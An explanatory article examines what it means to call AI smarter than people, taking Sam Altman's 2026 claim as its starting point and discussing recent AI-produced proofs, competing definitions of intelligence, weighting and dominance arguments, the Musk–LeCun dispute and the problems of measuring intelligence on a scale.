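# Comparing AI with human intelligence: what it means to call a machine smarter than a person

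## Claims that AI is smarter than a person

Comparisons between artificial intelligence and human intelligence are about as old as the computer. For decades they concerned single skills. Calculators outdid people at arithmetic, and later a program beat the world chess champion. In the 2020s the people who run AI companies began to say that a machine was smarter than a named person, the best scientists or everyone, without naming a particular skill. Researchers disagree about how to test such a claim, and some doubt that it has a clear meaning.

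Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made such a claim on 2 November 2026 at the opening of Adipec, an energy conference in Abu Dhabi. He said that AI had until recently been less smart, for the most part, than "our smartest scientists", but that "now it's mostly smarter than them". The National, whose editor interviewed him on stage, reported those words in *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). In a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, published by The Express Tribune as *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026), he dates the change from the start of the year and compares AI with "our smartest scientist", in the singular. He also said that AI could now do many parts of white-collar jobs. OpenAI had just agreed to supply its most advanced models to Abu Dhabi's state oil company, so he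 had a commercial interest in the claim.

The meaning of Altman's claim depends heavily on the word "mostly", which newspapers handled differently. Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* omits it from the headline and the first sentence. Yenidüzen's *Yapay zeka çoğu bilim insanından daha zeki*, in Turkish, reports that AI is smarter than most scientists, while Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, in Bulgarian, reports that it is smarter in most cases. A system that beat the best chemist alive at three tasks in four would make the Bulgarian version true, while one that beat ordinary chemists at everything but always lost to the best one would make only the Turkish version true. Altman's English is closer to the Bulgarian version, since "them" already refers to the smartest scientists.

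Altman had made similar claims before, about other people. Ahead of GPT-5's release in 2025, he told an audience in Berlin that he did not expect to be smarter than that model. Willow Roberts, in Digital Trends' *Sam Altman thinks GPT-5 will be smarter than him*, objected that nobody could know what criteria he was using. By September 2025 he considered the newest model already smarter than himself, according to Fortune (2025), which also reported Elon Musk's forecast that AI would pass the smartest human within a year. The next month, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI will be smarter than humans*, he said he did not think his son, born that year, would be smarter than AI. In November 2025 he made a narrower claim, quoted in Business Today (2025), that AI systems could outperform the smartest humans at some of the hardest intellectual competitions. Readers could check this claim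 because competitions have rules and published scores, but his later Abu Dhabi statement does not mention competitions.

On 1 December 2026, at a Las Vegas conference held by Amazon's cloud computing business, Altman said OpenAI's next class of models would be "like the smartest thing in the universe", according to TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing*. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) paraphrases him more modestly, as saying they would be the smartest thing in the universe that humanity knows of. Altman was making a forecast about models that outsiders could not yet test.

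### The evidence Altman offered

No report of the Abu Dhabi talk describes Altman giving evidence for the claim, and Dir.bg remarks on the lack of it. In the same conversation, he said that OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. He said that 10,000 agents (copies of an AI model that carry out work with some independence) had run for about four days and collaborated with "no hierarchy". The National noted that it could not immediately verify this.

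The details fit a result that OpenAI had published eight weeks earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for roughly 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can do so in finite time by forming a singularity, a point at which the solution stops being smooth. OpenAI released the paper with a version of the proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The run took 88 hours, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026), and the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages.

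This is better evidence than an exam result, because there was no published answer for the model to memorise. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepted the problem as solved, though it called the result "not without controversy". A mathematician accused OpenAI of making unfair use of his research. OpenAI acknowledged putting resources into the problem after learning that others were working on something similar, but denied having seen any of their work. In October, a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge also found that the Lean version of the proof does not correspond to the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

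A week before the Abu Dhabi talk, OpenAI said it had solved a second Millennium problem, on the foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders cannot yet use it as evidence for or against Altman's claim.

Altman spoke of scientists, but both proofs are in mathematics, where a computer can check the finished answer. It usually takes months of experiments to learn whether a biologist's idea was good. Even if both proofs hold, they are weak evidence of how well AI would do that kind of work.

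### Pachocki's sentence on comparability

Two months before Altman spoke, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the intelligence that comes from scaling up current methods "is not directly comparable to human intelligence". That is in tension with Altman's statement.

In context, the sentence does not rule out Altman's claim as fully as it seems to when read alone. Pachocki argues that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, because it only has to surpass enough of them. He adds that as machines surpass people in more and more abilities, it gets harder to tell how capable the machines are. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that machine intelligence is starting to exceed that of humans "in transformative ways", and he ends on the prospect of an alien intellect beyond our own. He compares machines and people on individual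 abilities but, unlike Altman, gives no overall verdict.

### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

The AI in these claims is a language model, or many copies of one working together. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During training, a program has the network predict the next token in passages from a huge body of text, compares the prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the values slightly to make the right token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The trained model writes an answer one token at a time, adding each to the text before computing the next. No engineer writes rules of grammar or chemistry into the network, which is why Pachocki describes AI as "grown more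 than designed".

A second kind of training, called reasoning training, changed what these models can do. The model writes out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before it answers, and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Pachocki dates OpenAI's first convincing results with the method to mid-2023. A reasoning model often does better if it may write more steps, so its performance, and therefore any comparison with people, depends partly on how much computing its owner is willing to pay for.

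Developers later connected models to search engines, programs that run code and ordinary computer screens. The software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts is called a harness. In the Navier–Stokes run, thousands of agents passed messages to one another, and OpenAI's researchers carried key ideas between groups of agents. One researcher, quoted by ETV Bharat, compared the staff's role to that of a bumblebee cross-pollinating. The "AI" in a claim that AI is smarter than a person may therefore be a bare model, a model in a harness, or a model in a harness with help from expert staff.

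Developers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Different models, and sometimes people, can attempt the same tasks, and the result is typically a percentage. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than abilities that are hard to measure. If he is right, benchmark scores will tend to overstate the models' overall ability, because benchmarks test what is easy to measure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company was moving on from benchmarks and needed to see how its models did in real work.

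### AGI and superintelligence

People comparing machines with humans often use the terms "narrow AI" and "superhuman", and both rest on the difference between narrow and general ability. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and forecaster, described narrow AI as systems that perform particular functions which once required human intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who quote him in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think "particular" is the key word in that definition. They also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that superhuman performance in a narrow domain is common, as when bats interpret sonar better than we do.

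Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. There is no single accepted definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under that definition, a machine could be AGI and still be worse than people at many tasks, including any work that nobody pays for.

Superintelligence is a higher standard. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The idea became famous because he argued that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), defined the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human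 performance in virtually all domains of interest. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk on the book, summarises Bostrom's case as the view that a runaway growth of machine intelligence is dangerous and, on modest assumptions, inevitable.

The phrase "mostly smarter" in Altman's November sentence meets neither definition, since Good requires superiority in every intellectual activity and Bostrom requires a large margin almost everywhere. Altman offered a looser standard in 2025, when he said that AI would begin to feel like something to call superintelligence once it makes scientific discoveries "humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). This standard is hard to apply, because mathematicians' failure to settle the Navier–Stokes problem in 90 years does not show that they never could have settled it.

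### Two views of the comparison

Behind the disagreement over Altman's sentence lie two pictures of what intelligence is.

On the one-scale view, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the linear model, all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Mice rank below chimpanzees, chimpanzees below people, and some people below others. A machine has a place in the same ranking and may move up. Specific strengths and weaknesses make the ranking less precise but don't invalidate it. Someone who holds this view can take Altman's sentence at face value and ask whether it is true.

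On the different-kind view, machine and human intelligence differ in ways that no single ranking captures. A machine may be far above people in one respect and far below them in a closely related one. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who compared the arrival of ChatGPT to the sudden appearance of a space alien that could talk with us, and asked what the nature of its intelligence was if it was not human. On this view, Altman's sentence has to be rewritten as a list of separate comparisons before anyone can check it.

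### What the sentence leaves open

Both camps would have to ask Altman what the machines are smarter at. Scientists solve well-posed questions, but they also choose problems, judge which results to trust and plan years of work. Fortune (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's own account in September 2026, people still set the company's research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the work they gave to agents. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Models may have improved by November, but Altman cited no evidence that people's role had changed.

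The sentence also doesn't specify how much smarter AI became. According to it, AI passed the smartest scientists at some point between January and November, which would be true whether the lead was small or large. "The smartest thing in the universe" is also only a rank. Measuring how much smarter would require a unit of intelligence, and it is not obvious that there is one.

A benchmark score, a proof and a year of useful laboratory work support different conclusions, and Altman did not say which kind of evidence he meant.

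The human side of the comparison is just as vague. "Our smartest scientists" could mean each of them alone or all of them together, with or without AI tools. In the Navier–Stokes run, as many as 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or at most 880,000 agent-hours, which is about a century of continuous running. Comparing that with one mathematician's week gives a different answer from comparing it with the combined effort of a research field. The model in that run was also unreleased and, by OpenAI's description, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time, so a claim that is true of that model may be false of the AI that readers can use.

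Finally, it is unclear whether "smarter" includes ingenuity, the ability to find a new idea that solves a problem known methods do not solve. A machine can achieve a lot without ingenuity by being fast, patient and widely read. A successful proof is not enough to show that a machine has it, because someone still has to work out which steps were new and who supplied them. This question is still open for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic announced on 20 November. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach himself and credits the company's model Claude with key steps.

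## Deciding what "smarter" means

Checking a claim like Altman's requires a definition of "smarter" that applies to both people and machines. Researchers have proposed several but do not agree on one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the economists Dominitz and Manski, quotes a 2007 remark by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". Legg and Hutter still proposed a mathematical definition, which researchers continue to debate.

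### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can be a person, a mouse or a program. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward, such as a maze, a board game or a chemistry laboratory.

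Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is limited.
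- V(π, μ) is the expected reward, meaning the total that the agent would collect in that environment on average.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.
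- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula needs unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

No computer can calculate this score exactly. To find K for an environment, one would have to check whether any program shorter than the best one found so far also simulates it. Some of those programs run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs. So a search can find a short program but can't, in general, prove that it is the shortest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable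 for evaluating real agents directly.

Even if someone could do the calculation, a second problem would remain, which is that K depends on the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The difference has a limit, because adding a translator of fixed length lets one machine run programs written for the other. Legg and Hutter took this as sufficient reassurance. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier paper, they "simply pick one universal Turing machine" (an idealised computer that can run any program) and keep it fixed. But K is an exponent in the formula, so if the translator is 100 bits long, changing machines can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 2^100, about 1 followed by 30 zeros.

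*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how badly this can disturb the ranking. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI achieves the highest possible score on the reference machine built into it. On a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any policy that a computer can carry out can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

A program that does nothing except press a left-hand button can outscore a scientist if its owner designs the reference machine. The owner can make the one-bit program "1" simulate an environment that rewards only agents that have never pressed anything else, and require every other program to begin with fifty zeros. The left-button environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others combined have a weight of at most 2^−50. The button-presser gets almost the highest possible score, and a scientist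 who starts by trying the right-hand button gets almost nothing.

Nobody would seriously propose that machine, but anyone who uses the formula still has to say which machine is the natural one. Leike and Hutter describe this choice as a long-standing open question.

The preference for simplicity also makes the measure a poor guide to the abilities in Altman's claim. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, far too little to describe a working laboratory. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of conditions on Earth do better on Earth. Dominitz and Manski object to the preference for simplicity itself,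 saying they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

### Learning, prediction and judgement

Legg and Hutter's formula measures how much an agent achieves. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed instead to measure how efficiently it learns. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks, relative to the knowledge it started with, the experience it received and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two players with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard at a new board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. By Chollet's definition, the first player is more intelligent.

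Chollet built a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), around this idea. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, class it among the attempts at a test that could compare very different systems. Under Chollet's definition, a model that proves a hard theorem after training on more mathematics than anyone could read might be more accomplished than a mathematician and still less intelligent. To decide, we would have to measure what each started with, and it isn't clear how to measure a childhood or the evolution of the human brain in the same units as training data.

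Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo prefers a definition based on prediction. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six candidates, based on IQ test results, complex problem-solving, earning rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting. Chen takes his criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a precise version of a vague everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory but not strictly right or wrong. The criteria are that a definition should be similar to the everyday concept, exact, fruitful for science and simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but would have almost nothing to do with what people mean by the word.

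Chen finds that prediction explains a lot about intelligence but leaves out how a prediction leads to useful behaviour. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability both to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions, and he thinks this definition could end the debate. It would give "more intelligent" the same meaning for AIs as for people, an advantage Chen considers important. Applying the definition to Altman's claim would require choosing which predictions count, because a language model may be much better than a chemist at predicting the next word of a paper but worse at predicting which flask will boil over.

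Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence is largely the ability to make a realistic list of the states the world might be in, which is where a decision maker begins in decision theory. A list is too short if it rules out possibilities without good reason, and too long if it includes possibilities that credible information rules out. They don't think that fast calculation makes a computer more intelligent than a person, any more than it makes an abacus more intelligent.

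Dominitz and Manski take their examples from missing data. Recent American election polls commonly have response rates below 2 per cent. A pollster who assumes that people who did not respond would vote like those who did rules out many possibilities, and polling more people at the same response rate would not solve the problem. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the dominant kind of AI will handle such problems better than people do. They also admit that "realistic" is nearly as vague as "intelligent", which makes their definition hard to turn into a score.

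### The weights behind a single score

These definitions disagree about what to measure, but a general verdict from any of them has to cover many tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's 2026 paper criticising the linear model, argues that a single score fails at this. To produce one, somebody has to divide mental work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure performance on each and combine the results. A Model X built this way might give a machine an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different number.

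An example with invented scores shows how this works. A machine and a scientist attempt four kinds of task, each marked out of 100.

| | Machine | Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 95 | 70 |
| Coding | 90 | 50 |
| Driving | 20 | 90 |
| Laboratory work | 10 | 85 |
| Average with equal weights | 53.75 | 73.75 |
| Average with weights of 40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent | 77 | 65.5 |

With equal weights, the scientist leads by 20 points. If proof and coding count for 40 per cent each, and driving and laboratory work for 10 per cent each, the machine leads by 11.5 points, even though their scores on each task are the same. If the two tasks within each pair have equal weight, the machine takes the lead when proof and coding together count for more than about 69 per cent of the total.

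With equal weights, the result depends on how someone has drawn up the list of tasks, so they are less neutral than they may look. Suppose the examiner counts three programming languages as separate tasks, and each party's mark is the same in all three. There are now six tasks, and both parties average 65.83. With four languages, the machine wins by 69.3 to 63.6.

The rule for combining scores matters too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that a model might penalise serious incompetence at an important task, however good the other results. One way is to raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results, instead of adding the weighted scores. With the weights that favoured the machine (40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent), the scientist then wins by 64.0 to 63.5.

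Prices could supply less arbitrary weights. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) argues that AGI may make no sense as a scientific goal but is coherent as an economic one, meaning a technology that covers enough tasks to make human intelligence no longer economically viable. A test based on this idea would weight tasks by what employers pay for them. It would help forecast employment, but it would measure market value, which can change even when abilities don't. For example, if machines made proofs nearly free, proofs would lose most of their weight and the machines' scores would fall.

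Altman narrows the choice a little by comparing AI with scientists. One could weight tasks by their importance in scientific work, but the weights would differ between sciences. A pure mathematician may never enter a laboratory, while an experimental chemist may spend most of the week in one. The machine in the table could therefore be smarter than the mathematician at mathematical research and still be much worse than the chemist at experimental chemistry.

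### Rankings that survive a change of weights

Defenders of the one-scale view can accept all this but reply that it matters only in close cases. Suppose that, on a list of twenty tasks, a mouse beats a person by 80 to 30 at finding food by smell and loses the other nineteen by 5 to 90. The mouse would rank higher overall only if smell counted for more than 63 per cent of the total, over twelve times its share under equal weighting. The machine in the earlier example needs only 69 per cent of the weight to fall on tasks that already make up half the list. A ranking that holds under almost any reasonable weights is hardly arbitrary, even if no one can give it an exact number.

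Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede part of this, accepting that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues also argue, in an article that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises, that an exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary but that some cases are still clear. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, despite its superhuman arithmetic.

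Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people wrote the list. Humans do well in the environments they favour, and would fail almost completely in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. A commenter on *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 forum post, adds that a chimpanzee would probably beat an athletic man at working out a safe route through the treetops, which is a mental task as well as a physical one. This is a good objection to ranking all possible minds, but it has less force against Altman's claim, because the tasks in that claim come from human science.

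A better reason to doubt that the mouse example carries over to AI is that an AI's abilities may not go together as a person's do. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others (a pattern psychologists summarise as the general factor, *g*), so moderate changes in the weights often leave the order of two people as it was. In the forum post, the complaint is that AI lacks this regularity. Its author asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write code and use dozens of languages, for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401.

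A commenter reported that a model released the next day managed the 269 words. Another commenter agreed that a single number is a poor description of current models, but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. If so, a single scale would be misleading only during that short transition and adequate before and after it. Altman's "mostly" puts his claim in that period, when the weights matter most.

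### Dominance

A dominance comparison avoids the problem of weights. Decision theorists say that one action weakly dominates another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski report near-universal agreement that a decision maker should discard a dominated action. The same test can compare two agents, with tasks in place of states. Agent A dominates agent B if A does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

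If A dominates B, no choice of weights can put B ahead. A's lead in the weighted average is the sum of its leads on each task, each multiplied by that task's weight. Dominance means that none of these leads is negative, and weights never are, so the sum can't be negative. If every task has a positive weight, A is strictly ahead.

Arguments about size are easier than arguments about intelligence. "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" parodies familiar objections to machine intelligence by applying them to the idea of machines larger than people. "Larger" is vague too, since it could refer to height, weight or volume, but a lorry is still larger than a person because it exceeds the person on all three.

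Neither party in the four-task example dominates the other. One lost task is enough to rule out dominance, so adding tasks can remove it but can't restore it. Suppose a machine is better than a scientist at 95 per cent of all tasks. Its chance of winning every task in a random draw of 50 is about 8 per cent, and in a draw of 100 it is below 1 per cent. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson's similar observation about decision rules, that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

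It is much easier to avoid being dominated than to dominate. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can outperform it in one environment without doing worse in another. The button-pressing program from the earlier example has a similar guarantee, because no agent can beat it in the environment that rewards only pressing left.

I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would outperform people at every intellectual task, and Bostrom's superintelligence would do so at nearly every one. Altman made a weaker claim by saying "mostly", which allows that the best scientists are still better at some tasks. His claim is neither definitely true nor definitely false until someone specifies how much those tasks count.

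### Musk and LeCun on superintelligence

In a public quarrel three weeks after Altman's talk, people supplied the weights without mentioning them. On 22 November 2026, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived, adding "Welcome to the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and technological change speeds up dramatically. Musk's post did not name the model he meant or give specific evidence (El Cronista, 2026). Nobody had checked the proof when Giella (2026) wrote about it the next day in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*.

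Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied the same day. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes him as objecting that there was still no level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself in all conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while developers have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called the result "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

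Musk's reply about the proof puts nearly all the weight on the first row of the four-task table, while LeCun puts his on driving and physical work. They could agree on every score and still disagree about superintelligence. LeCun has the stronger position if "superintelligence" has Bostrom's meaning, because one success can't establish so broad a lead. Musk's defenders could answer that Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance, and that handling objects depends partly on having good hands.

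LeCun also changed what he was measuring. The proof is evidence of what machines can achieve, but he judged them by how efficiently they learn, as Chollet proposed, when he compared a 17-year-old's 20 hours of driving practice with billions of hours of data. One user answered that the 17-year-old had actually had 17 years of training. Chollet's definition runs into the same difficulty again, because the result depends on whether a childhood spent seeing and moving counts as practice for driving.

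Part of the disagreement was about facts. Another user replied that self-driving cars better than human drivers were already carrying paying passengers, whether or not they met the level 5 definition. Musk may agree. According to a news item reposted on a web forum in *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), he also connected the singularity that day with a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software. If the item is accurate, he too gives driving some weight, but rates the machines' driving more highly than LeCun does. Accident records could help settle that disagreement, but they couldn't show how much driving should count towards superintelligence.

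### Realism and pluralism about intelligence

Some researchers would say that the weights are arbitrary only because nobody yet understands what intelligence is. Before physicists understood heat, people could have argued similarly over how to combine the readings of different thermometers. Oldenburg and colleagues call the view behind this argument intelligence realism. Realists hold that intelligence is a single process, the same in every system that has it, that science can discover this process, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it.

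Intelligence pluralists deny all three claims. They think there are many processes, each making sense only in its own setting. The desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, which works well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that this looks like one problem only to an outside observer.

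Realism is close to the one-scale view and pluralism to the different-kind view, but the match isn't exact. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that a realist doesn't have to believe that all systems can be put in a single ranking, since different systems may be best under different limits on time or memory. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single ranking but still describe systems as more or less general, which a strict pluralist would not do.

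The two positions lead to different expectations. If realists are right, a model that improves at mathematics because its general ability has grown should also improve at tasks its developers did not train it for. On this view, its remaining failures come from missing abilities, which engineers can add through further training or larger models, and the main danger is a system that surpasses people in general ability and pursues its own goals. Realists therefore tend to favour rules that apply to any sufficiently capable model, whatever its use.

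Pluralists expect improvement mainly where developers have collected data and set targets. They expect some failures to persist as models get larger, because the machine is doing something different from what a person does. They worry more about harms in particular settings, such as bias in criminal justice or the loss of jobs, and prefer rules for each use. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on this side. She borrows a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said that calling such advances first steps towards general intelligence is like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

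The evidence so far doesn't settle the matter. Several of the failures Oldenburg and colleagues list, in common-sense physics and in understanding other people's beliefs, come from studies published in 2023 and 2024, and models have changed a great deal since. When a failure disappears, as the word-counting one did, a realist sees general ability growing, while a pluralist can suspect that developers trained for that task. Tasks that nobody has trained for are more informative, but outsiders rarely know enough about a company's training data to identify them.

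Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism also has a drawback. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. A strict pluralist could not call Altman's claim false, because on that view there is no common standard by which to judge the machine less intelligent.

### Vallor's objection to task-based definitions

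Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks comparing scores on tasks is a mistake. At a machine-learning conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, why he called coming systems "superhuman" when they lacked conscious self-reflection, empathy and moral intelligence. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024), she recounts his view that such a system would beat people at a "vast array of tasks". She objects that this treats a human being as "nothing more than a particularly versatile task-completion machine".

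Part of her argument is about the word "superhuman", which she says means human but more so. Cheetahs and aeroplanes are faster than any runner, but nobody calls them superhuman, because they are a different sort of thing. Superman does qualify, because he loves, grieves and doubts as humans do, in addition to having his powers.

Vallor's objection doesn't rule out a machine proving theorems better than a mathematician. It is strongest against moving from many such results to a judgment about people as a whole. "Smarter" is a narrower word than "superhuman", so the objection applies less to Altman's claim than it did to Bengio's. But some of what she lists is arguably part of being a good scientist. A researcher who refuses to run a harmful experiment, or who notices that a student has stopped asking questions, uses a kind of intelligence that a list like proof, coding, driving and laboratory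 work leaves out. Examiners could turn some of this into further tasks, but not consciousness, which Vallor says AI lacks, because it isn't a level of performance.

Vallor goes further in the abstract of a later talk at the Santa Fe Institute, where she urges scientists to help remove the concept of general intelligence from research and policy. She compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning materials released. She wants people to stop asking when AGI will arrive and ask instead which capabilities, human or not, people and the planet need but do not already have.

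## Measuring how much smarter

Altman puts AI ahead of the smartest scientists but doesn't say by how much. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and one of OpenAI's largest backers, told shareholders in June 2024 that AI "10,000 times smarter" than people would arrive within about ten years. He didn't name a unit. If someone says that a lorry weighs ten times as much as a car, we can check by weighing both in kilograms. Son's claim requires human intelligence to be an amount that can be multiplied by 10,000.

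### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales of measurement by the comparisons they allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the runner in second place may have finished a hundredth of a second behind the winner rather than taking twice as long.

An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is set by convention. A 20 °C day isn't twice as hot as a 10 °C day, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. Ratios between differences, however, are the same in both units. A rise from 10 to 30 °C is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20 °C, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

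A ratio scale also has a true zero, the point at which there is none of the thing. Time, weight and money work this way, so ten minutes is twice five minutes in any unit.

"Smarter" needs only an ordinal scale, while "10,000 times smarter" needs a ratio scale. A ratio scale for intelligence has to have a true zero and also follow what people mean by the word. Neuron count meets only the first requirement. A person has about 86 billion neurons and an African elephant has about 257 billion, so on this scale elephants would be three times as smart as people.

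### IQ as a scale

An IQ score is a rank turned into a number, not an amount of intelligence. The makers of an IQ test give the test to a few thousand people, rank the results and assign scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who does better than half the population scores 100. Doing better than 84 per cent gives a score of 115, and doing better than 97.7 per cent gives 130.

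IQ scores can rank people only up to about 195. An IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above the mean, which about one person in 31,600 would reach. Roughly one person in 8 billion would reach 195, which makes it the score of the single highest scorer alive. An IQ of 200 corresponds to one person in 76 billion, about nine times as many people as are alive, so we wouldn't expect anyone to have it. In practice, scores become guesswork well below 195, because a sample of a few thousand people is unlikely to include even one person at 160.

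"Twice the IQ" means nothing, because the ratio between two scores depends on the scale the test makers chose. IQ scores usually have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the makers had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, as some school examiners do, the same two people who now score 140 and 70 would score 767 and 300. The higher score would then be more than two and a half times the lower one, instead of twice.

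In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455. "We would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do," he writes. A test designed for people also may not measure the same ability in a machine.

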